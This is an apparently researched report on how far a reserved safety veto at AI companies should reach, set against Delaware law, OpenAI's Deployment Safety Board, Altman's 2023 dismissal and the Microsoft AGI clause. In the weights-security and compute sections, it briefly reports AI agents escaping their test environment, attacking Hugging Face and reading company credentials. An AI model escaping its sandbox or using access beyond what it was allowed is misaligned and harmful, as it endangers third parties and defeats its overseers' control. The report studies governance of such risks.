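# Which decisions should a safety veto at an AI company cover?

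## What a reserved safety power is and which decisions it might cover

A reserved power is a right, written into a company's charter or a contract, by which a named body must approve or may block certain decisions that management or the board would otherwise take alone. Investors have long asked for such rights. For example, a fund that buys part of a start-up will often insist that the founders get its consent before they sell the company. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have taken the less usual step of giving power to bodies that do not answer to investors, in the hope that these bodies will put safety first when it conflicts with profit. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board has an approval right over safety and security matters, and at Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors.

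The scope of a reserved safety power, meaning the set of decisions it covers, depends on how "safety" is interpreted. Outsiders do not know the scope of the one at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) points out that the company has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The phrase might cover only the release of new models. It might also cover how the company guards its models against theft, how it divides up its computing power and whom it does business with, in which case the committee holding the power would be running much of the company.

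### Who decides by default

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of the state's corporation law (*Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*), the board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is a company's founding legal document and ranks above its bylaws. In practice, the board picks a chief executive, who hires the people who make most of the decisions. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic noted when it announced its trust, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares.

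Under the business judgment rule, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the centrepiece of the state's corporation law, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care, in good faith and without conflicts of interest, even if it turned out badly. So a board that hears out its safety staff, weighs the evidence and releases a dangerous model anyway has probably met its duties to the company. The rule does not let directors break the law for profit, so a statute on AI safety could bind them where corporate law does not.

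Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of a PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in the charter. This is only a weak safety duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing, though in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. The law also treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

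The first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors in a change of control came on 29 July 2026. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the dispute, over a rescue financing that could raise two lenders' stake in a student-loan company from about 25% to about 85%. The court held that PBC directors need not follow the usual rule of seeking the best price reasonably available when control changes hands. It then dismissed the claim under the safe harbour, because the plaintiffs had challenged only the search for better financing and never alleged that the directors ignored the other interests they must balance. The same protection would seem to cover both a board that gave up revenue for safety and a board that did the reverse, provided each kept good minutes. PBC status therefore lets directors refuse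 a decision on safety grounds, but gives nobody else the power to make them refuse.

A company can take a decision away from its board in two main ways. It can write the power into its charter, using the exception in section 141(a), or it can sign a contract with a current or prospective stockholder. Section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, lets the company promise in such a contract to get the consent of some person or body before it takes "actions specified in the contract". The contract cannot contradict the charter.

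Delaware's legislature added that section after a court struck down parts of an agreement that required pre-approval for so many actions that it "rendered the Board an advisory body" (quoted in JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*). The state's supreme court later reversed the ruling because the suit was filed too late. It did not decide how far section 141(a) limits such agreements, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. A very wide safety veto could therefore still face a legal challenge, especially if its holder used it often.

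### Four kinds of power

People tend to use "veto" to mean several different things. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, contains four of them.

When someone holds a power to approve or block a decision, the company cannot act until the holder agrees. For example, the for-profit arm needs the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its stated mission or sells material assets. If the holder stays silent, the change or sale does not happen, so management has good reason to bring the proposal to the holder and explain it.

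A power to order a measure, by contrast, lets the company proceed unless the holder of the power intervenes. OpenAI's committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But the committee cannot order anything about a problem it never hears of.

The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit arm. This power covers every kind of decision, but it works slowly and through other people. The holder can replace a director who voted for a reckless release, but by then the release will have happened. Anthropic's trust relies on this kind of power. Delaware law makes it fairly secure, since only the class of shares that elected a director can vote to remove that director without cause.

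The last power is a right to advance notice. California's attorney general must receive notice at least 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the for-profit arm. Notice alone doesn't block the change, but three weeks is long enough to object or go to court.

Strictly speaking, only the power to approve or block a decision is a reserved power, though the power to order a halt to a release comes close. The other two matter because observers may think a holder has a veto when it has only one or both of these.

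### Four decisions that might fall within scope

Model release is the obvious decision for a safety veto to cover. By September 2026 OpenAI had classed Astra, a model it had not yet released, as having critical cyber capabilities, according to Not For Private Gain. Releasing such a model without working safeguards would give those capabilities to anyone with an account. But when to release a model is also one of the most commercial decisions a technology company makes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, with "real commercial consequences". Investors do not always react badly to a delay, though the evidence here is only one day's share price: when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November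 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

The security of weights is less visible. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, and a human thief with that access could search for weights.

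Better protection takes staff and time. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights, and moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance its models. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay, which came eleven days after a stock market debut that followed an $81 billion share offering. This was plainly a decision about staffing and product schedules as well as security, so a holder with a say over "security" could claim a say over all of it.

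Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, raises the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's escaped agents did harm while running in the company's own training and tests, where no release decision was involved, so a power over release alone would have missed them. It would also miss much internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. After their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some uses of compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recounted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the company had paused its own model training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents with its own agents.

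But compute is also a major expense. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A body that could decide how the company uses that capacity would influence nearly every product plan.

Partnerships are the hardest decisions to place inside or outside a safety veto. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed it. A military customer may use a model where mistakes kill people and the developer cannot monitor its use, so the contract's terms may be the developer's best chance to rule a use out. But AI companies also need partners' money to survive. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's directors took on investors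 after they realised that donations would not pay for their plans, and that Microsoft went on to commit up to $13 billion.

### Three ways to write the scope

Drafters can list the actions that need approval. California's agreement with OpenAI does this for six kinds of corporate change, including new voting shares and sales of material assets. Anyone can check a proposed deal against such a list in a few minutes. But the drafters have to think of every such action beforehand, and AI companies keep finding new things to do.

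A purpose standard avoids that by describing what the decisions are about. The same agreement gives OpenAI's safety committee an approval right over actions "relating to safety and security", tied to the development and deployment of models. Such a standard can cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but it can also cover almost anything or almost nothing, depending on who interprets it.

The remaining method uses a measurable trigger, an event or finding that activates the power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, that it must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach a required level of security for that model. The rule binds G42 itself and gives no outside body a veto, but a charter could borrow the wording. Measurable triggers still require judgment. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe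 that rules "relocate" discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. For example, G42 presumes that a model is below its danger threshold if it does worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model already judged to be safely below that threshold, which gives whoever picks the benchmarks a good deal of influence over the result.

The methods can diverge widely. Suppose, for example, a company wants to install a copy of its newest, unreleased model on a cloud partner's servers so the partner's engineers can adapt it for their customers.

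| How the charter describes the scope | Does the company need the holder's approval? |
|---|---|
| A list: public release of a model, sale of the company, any training run above a set size | No. Nothing on the list has happened. |
| A purpose standard: "decisions relating to safety" | Disputed. The holder points out that the weights are leaving the building; management calls it a sales contract. |
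| A measurable trigger: any transfer of a model that scores above 50% on a set test of cyberattack skill | Not at first, because the model scores 47%. Yes after a retest with better tools, when it scores 56%. |

If the drafter had thought to list "transfer of weights to a third party", the veto would clearly have covered the deal, but also every harmless transfer of an old, weak model. The methods can also be combined. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short published list, with thresholds built in, of actions that an independent supervisor could stop: starting a training run above a stated amount of compute, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment).

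### Contest, narrowing and capture

A reserved power that looks strong on paper can still fail, and three kinds of failure are worth checking for in every case. One is contest, in which people dispute what the power covers. In the invented example, a court might eventually agree with the holder, but long after the partner's engineers got the model.

Narrowing means reading or rewriting the scope of a safety power so that it covers less. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two ways a company might do this. It could expand the exceptions to the supervisor's access until they cover the parts that matter, or it could write the list of triggers so that none ever applies. Narrowing is harder to spot than an open quarrel because the holder keeps its title.

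Capture means that the holder of a safety power comes under the influence of those it should check. Rosenbacke and colleagues test for it by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. Pressure can come from others besides shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points to "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits, whom an AI company can hardly do without.

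A holder may also intervene too much. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians who answer to nobody can both hurt investors and set back their own cause. If they are right, a wide scope has a drawback even when the holder is honest and independent, because a clumsy holder can do more damage with it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Seven cases bear on these questions. Four come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose powers are at issue: OpenAI's arrangements before 2025, a clause about advanced AI in its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's current safety committee, and Anthropic's trust. The other three are Ben & Jerry's independent board, the vetoes that investors hold in Delaware companies, and the golden shares that give governments special approval rights over a company's decisions. These three have nothing to do with AI, but they provide a longer record of people outside management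 using a power over some class of decisions, and of others disputing its limits.

Fried and Reiter found only three firms where guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bosch and Patagonia don't qualify because their mission-driven owners have no outside investors to override. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the missions of their controlling bodies are closely aligned with those investors' interests. Two of the three firms that qualify went through a public crisis, but a sample of three is too small to support much of a conclusion. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

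The record probably also overrepresents failures, because quiet compromises don't become public. For about two decades, Ben & Jerry's independent directors and its owner, Unilever, settled their conflicts privately, and outsiders know little about how they did it.

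## OpenAI before 2025: a release review board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Years before OpenAI's current safety committee existed, some of the company's releases needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its main investor. The directors of the OpenAI nonprofit had a much broader power, since they could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, by some accounts partly because of how he had dealt with the DSB. He returned four days later, and three of the four directors who had voted against him soon left the board.

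### What the Deployment Safety Board had to approve

OpenAI and Microsoft both described the DSB in October 2023, when the British government asked AI developers to set out their safety policies before a summit. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". It did not cover earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a given size. Microsoft said the process began in 2021 and that the review came before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", which would include Microsoft putting an OpenAI model into one of its own products. Staff wrote up the risks they had found and the tests they had run, and the DSB reviewed this. Microsoft then did a separate safety review of the finished product.

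In these descriptions, neither company named the DSB's members, gave the threshold, or explained what would happen if the two sides disagreed. OpenAI called the process approval and Microsoft called it review, a difference that matters if only one side wants to go ahead. A contract between them may have settled these questions, but neither company mentioned one.

The DSB covered only model release, one of the four kinds of decision that a safety veto might cover. It had no say over compute, and it could hardly check the partnership with Microsoft, because Microsoft helped run the DSB. OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore run those models on its own machines.

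The threshold also left out ChatGPT. OpenAI called GPT-4, released in March 2023, the "first eligible deployment", so ChatGPT, launched four months earlier on an older model, must have fallen below it. The threshold may have been right if only capability mattered, but the launch turned OpenAI into a consumer company almost overnight, and the nonprofit's directors had no warning of it. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and one of those directors, testified in 2026 that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern".

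### Disputes over what the board had approved

The most detailed account of the DSB's troubles is in an excerpt from a book on OpenAI, which *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey published in 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later looked into the matter and learned that the DSB had approved only one. Nobody in this account argued that the other two didn't need approval, but the directors had the wrong information about whether they had received it.

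The test in India was a more serious breach. Microsoft tested GPT-4 there in its Bing search engine without the DSB's approval, and accounts differ on OpenAI's role. *OpenAI #12*, a post by the AI blogger Zvi, reports Hagey's account that Altman allowed the test and did not tell the directors. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, summarising a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur on the nonprofit's board, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

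Microsoft's public defence concerned which model it had used. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". A spokesman told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but after *The New Yorker* published its investigation, the company confirmed that they had. In these statements Microsoft did not claim that a limited test fell outside the DSB's remit, and its own description of that remit would have made the claim difficult. The remit was worded clearly enough in this case, but the need for DSB approval did not stop a partner that had the model from testing it on users.

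It was unclear whether the DSB had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. If the DSB had to approve every deployment of a model above the threshold, GPT-4 Turbo presumably needed approval, since it was at least roughly as capable as GPT-4. If the review applied only to a model's "first release", someone could argue that GPT-4 Turbo was an update to a model that had already had its review. Zvi, who is generally scathing about Altman's conduct, thinks skipping the review would not have been a crazy decision.

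Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the DSB, and that the company's top lawyer denied saying so. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission, Murati testified under oath about what appears to be the same episode. Peters (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. She concluded that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing", and to be safe she made sure the model went through the DSB.

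The review took place because one executive doubted what she had heard and chose the cautious reading. She would not have had to investigate if a rule had sent doubtful cases to the DSB itself. Instead, whether a release needed review depended on OpenAI's lawyers, or on Altman's account of their view.

The trial made this episode less clear as well. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. That is a reasonable view of a director's job, though Schizer was a paid expert for Musk's side. But if Murati was talking about the same model, the lawyer was wrong to assume that Altman had released it without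 a safety review.

### OpenAI's answer, and how much weight the testimony can bear

OpenAI has mainly responded to the former directors by citing the independent review that followed the dismissal. In 2024, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said in response that it was "disappointed" that she kept returning to these issues. The company added that the review had found that the directors' decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security. When a reporter asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them."

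At the trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

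The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Since the case was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and its turn towards profit, the verdict doesn't show whose memory of the DSB was right.

Most of the witnesses have something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own votes, and Murati now runs a rival company. Hagey's report closely matches Murati's testimony, but the two may not be independent, because Zvi presumes that Murati was one of Hagey's sources. But Murati wanted Altman back in 2023 and criticised the directors in the same testimony, so it is hard to dismiss her as their ally. It seems fairly safe to believe that Altman gave Murati a wrong account of the legal advice, but it is harder to know whether he meant to mislead her.

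### November 2023

The OpenAI nonprofit controlled the for-profit company. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive whenever they judged that the mission required it, and investors had no seats on the board. McCauley testified that she had thought of the structure as built to resist investors' pressure, though it relied on management to keep the directors informed. The board once had nine members, but by Zvi's count three of Altman's allies had left without being replaced. That left six directors, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. The six were Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

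Sutskever had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year. He approached Toner and wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Murati supplied much of the evidence, including screenshots of her messages. Several of the complaints did not concern safety reviews. For example, Altman had not told the directors that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it. He had also told Sutskever, falsely according to Hagey, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

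On 16 November the four directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call. The public statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

The directors then refused to explain their decision even to OpenAI's executives. Zvi thinks they were protecting Murati as their source, but they did not tell Murati the reasons either. She and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit otherwise. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

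*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that Murati was in touch with Altman about a possible return while privately supporting his removal. When he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Fortune (2026) reports that her reply became a popular joke during the trial.

The directors soon replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, then signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had started the effort to remove Altman. Murati later testified that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

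Microsoft had no vote, but it supported Altman and could offer the staff jobs. Zilis recalled its chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them", and found the remark terrifying. The directors kept their legal power over Altman throughout, but they gave in because using it would have left their nonprofit in charge of a company with almost no staff.

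Altman returned after four days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and only D'Angelo stayed. In March 2024, after the outside investigation closed, the board added four directors, including Altman, according to Zvi's account at the time. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the newcomers did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left. The board kept its power to dismiss the chief executive, but its membership changed. This comes close to capture, although Zvi noted that none of the newcomers had known strong ties to Altman.

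### Whether a veto would have served the directors better

Suppose the directors themselves had held the right to approve each major release. When Altman told them in winter 2022 that the DSB had cleared three enhancements to GPT-4, they could have asked for the paperwork and held back the two that lacked it. This would have delayed two features by some weeks. It is hard to imagine 750 people resigning over that, and because the stakes were so much smaller than in dismissing Altman, management would have had reason to believe that the directors would block a release.

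A veto would also have been easier to explain. To justify the dismissal, the directors had to prove a pattern of dishonesty, and they thought they couldn't do that without exposing the people who had told them about it. To hold back a release, they would only have had to point out that the review was missing, which wouldn't have exposed anyone. They could also have used a veto many times and learned from it, but they had only one attempt at the dismissal and, by most accounts, including sympathetic ones, handled it badly.

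The directors' complaint, however, was about candour. Toner testified that no single action led to the dismissal and that the problem was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty. Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". The directors believed Altman had misled them about his investments and about what other directors had said, and a right to block releases would not have addressed that. If they were correct, they would have had to consider dismissing him anyway.

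A veto would have depended on Altman's candour too. The directors can't refuse a launch they only hear about afterwards, as happened with ChatGPT and the Indian test. OpenAI already had a narrow approval right in the DSB, and by these accounts Microsoft ignored it once and Altman misreported it at least once. If managers evade an approval right, the directors' main remedy is to replace them. The two powers therefore work better together, because directors can use the veto for ordinary disagreements about a model and dismiss a chief executive who evades it.

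A veto over OpenAI's own releases would not have stopped Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, because Microsoft could run the model itself. To stop the test, the directors would have needed a say over the terms on which OpenAI handed over its weights, or a clause in the partnership contract letting them halt Microsoft's deployments. This is a fairly strong reason to extend a safety veto beyond release, at least to the point where a model leaves the company. It is a weaker reason to give the veto holder a say over partnerships in general, since a single clause about deployment might have been enough.

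None of this settles whether the directors acted for safety reasons. Zvi argues that they dismissed Altman for ordinary misconduct and that his allies invented the story of a safety coup. But the two motives are hard to separate, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety reviews, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian test among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

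There is also no good evidence that the missing reviews made anyone less safe. Zvi suggests that the chatbot from the Indian test may have permanently affected later AI models, because text about it entered their training data, but nobody seems to have measured this. A proper review might not have caught much either, since Toner testified that the DSB's methods became only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The episode is better evidence of how well approval and dismissal powers withstand pressure than of how much they improve safety.

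Toner and McCauley drew a broader lesson in a 2024 article quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. They wrote that self-governance of OpenAI's kind "will not suffice", even with every advantage, and needs regulation behind it. Their experience suggests that a private power is fragile when employees and a major partner both oppose its use. But they had tried only the most drastic power available, so their experience is weaker evidence about milder ones.

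OpenAI then moved towards powers milder than dismissing the chief executive. A month after the dismissal, it published a plan under which executives would decide whether a model was safe enough to deploy and the directors could reverse their decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). An advisory group would send its safety reports to both the executives and the directors, so the directors would no longer depend on Altman alone to learn what the reviewers had found. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was also describing a Safety and Security Committee that could delay a major release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

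## The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained one clause that could have cut Microsoft off from a model. Microsoft's licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of the work people do, and the nonprofit's directors were to decide when OpenAI had reached it. The clause did not apply to the GPT-4 test in India, because the directors had never found GPT-4 to be AGI. Between 2019 and 2026 the two companies reportedly changed the definition of AGI, then added a panel of outside experts, and finally dropped most of the terms that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

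### What the directors could decide

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power. It said that building a product would mean changing its focus, so it chose to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI later wrote on its website, "The board determines when we've attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not extend to AGI (Fortune, 2024). Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the first agreements gave his company no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

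The directors' finding would change what Microsoft could claim under the contract, without anyone else's consent. This was not quite a reserved power, since the directors had no proposal to approve or block. On paper, the clause gave control over the most valuable part of OpenAI's largest partnership to a body with a safety mission.

A finding of AGI would have left the nonprofit free to decide what to do with its most advanced systems, and Microsoft would have lost access to them. Without one, Microsoft kept its licence and OpenAI kept a partner that funded it and built supercomputers for it. The directors therefore had a strong reason to avoid considering the question. In his 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon published, Elon Musk alleged that the board had made no finding of AGI and that the technology therefore stayed with Microsoft. Musk had an interest in the answer, but the terms OpenAI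 published did have a gap, since they set no date by which the directors had to consider the question.

They would also have struggled to answer it. The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract, a 36-page document that became public as a trial exhibit, has almost the same wording, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a report in The Verge. But the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular, so a lawyer could argue that a dozen specialised models that together outperform people don't count. OpenAI's 2019 announcement described AGI in a third way, as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A model might fit that description but be unable to do most paid work, a lot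 of which is physical.

The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to tell whether a system outperforms people at them before it has been used in the real world, or while legal and ethical constraints slow its use. This is a particular problem for a safety trigger, because the directors would want to know before they handed the system to Microsoft, and much of the evidence would arrive afterwards.

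### A price on AGI

The next version comes from press reports about a contract the companies had not disclosed. In December 2024, The Information described an agreement from 2023, the year Microsoft made its largest investment, of $10 billion. Its reporters relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability" to make enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the most they could ever be owed. The documents put the profits required at about $100 billion.

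According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems still had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and they also had to pass the profit test. Many people took the same report to mean that AGI was now defined only by a sum of money. If The Decoder's summary is right, a hugely profitable but limited chatbot would not have counted as AGI, and the profit test could only have postponed a finding that the directors might otherwise have made.

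OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and $100 billion was roughly the total of those caps. The licence would therefore run until OpenAI's systems could generate enough money to pay those investors in full, so a clause that had limited what investors could get from OpenAI now helped to guarantee their returns.

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most office work better than people and can also break into well-defended computer networks, and its safety staff advise against selling it. Under the 2019 wording, the directors could declare the system AGI and keep it from Microsoft. Under the reported 2023 wording, Microsoft could reply that a system too dangerous to sell cannot generate $100 billion in profit. Microsoft could make the same argument about a system that OpenAI had to sell cheaply because three competitors had something similar. Profit is a poor measure of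 capability in both cases, but the first is worse because the danger itself would keep the system from qualifying as AGI.

The profit figure still left room for judgment. The reported test was about the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have to estimate from forecasts of prices, costs and competition, and the reports do not make clear who. A test of profits already earned would have been years from being met, since OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029. In July 2024, OpenAI's public description still gave the decision to the board. The passage Fortune quoted from it did not mention profit, so anyone relying on that passage would have thought the directors were applying a test of capability alone.

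Under this version, a decision that OpenAI had reached AGI would have harmed Microsoft far less than before, because it would have come only when OpenAI could pay the early investors everything they were due. Without that decision, the licence continued. The Decoder also relays a source's claim that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a licence that ended at AGI. If the source was right, even a decision that AGI had been reached might have changed little for some years.

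By the end of 2024, OpenAI was considering dropping the clause to attract more investment from Microsoft, according to DatacenterDynamics, citing the Financial Times. Sam Altman told a conference that December that at the start "we had no idea we were going to be a product company" or how much capital the company would need, and that with hindsight "we would have picked a different structure".

### A panel to check the declaration

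In 2025 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman believed his company was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella was sceptical, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism. Each man's view suited his company, though both may have been sincere.

Microsoft had a fair complaint about the original terms. It had invested billions of dollars in a partnership that OpenAI could sharply curtail by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm and could lose up to $10 billion if it missed a year-end deadline, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, another article from The Verge.

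The new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, left it to OpenAI to declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration, so neither company could settle the matter alone. But the companies did not publish a definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or the names of its members, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained. Altman and Nadella then showed on a joint podcast that they shared neither a definition nor a timeline, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

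A panel is hard to judge without knowing what test it applies. The members would need to be good at financial forecasting if the $100 billion condition was still in the contract, or to know about AI and a great many jobs if it wasn't. If the contract left "AGI" vague, whoever appointed the experts would have a large influence on the result.

The panel also could do nothing about a declaration of AGI that came too late or never came, which was Musk's complaint and the error that matters more for safety. Under the published terms, it became involved after OpenAI had declared AGI, and nothing let it open its own inquiry. It could therefore protect Microsoft only from a premature declaration.

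By then, though, a declaration of AGI would no longer have kept the technology from Microsoft. The October terms extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase OpenAI did not explain. If the panel had confirmed AGI, OpenAI would have benefited commercially, because Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Of the terms that depended on an AGI declaration, only Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods had much to do with who controls advanced AI.

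The October deal also contained a trigger based on compute. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. Engineers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, without having to agree on what intelligence is. OpenAI gave no figure for the thresholds and wrote only that they were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they presumably didn't affect anything Microsoft was then doing.

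### What still depends on AGI

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) issued a joint statement to reassure people that their agreement stood. They wrote that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", but again did not publish the definition. The table compares the October terms with the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced two months later, on 27 April.

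| Term of the agreement | Effect of AGI under the October 2025 terms | Position after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Exclusivity ends | The licence is already non-exclusive |
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models for software developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Exclusivity ends | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
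| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | The revenue share ends once the panel verifies AGI | Payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | None; it runs through 2032 | It runs through 2032 |
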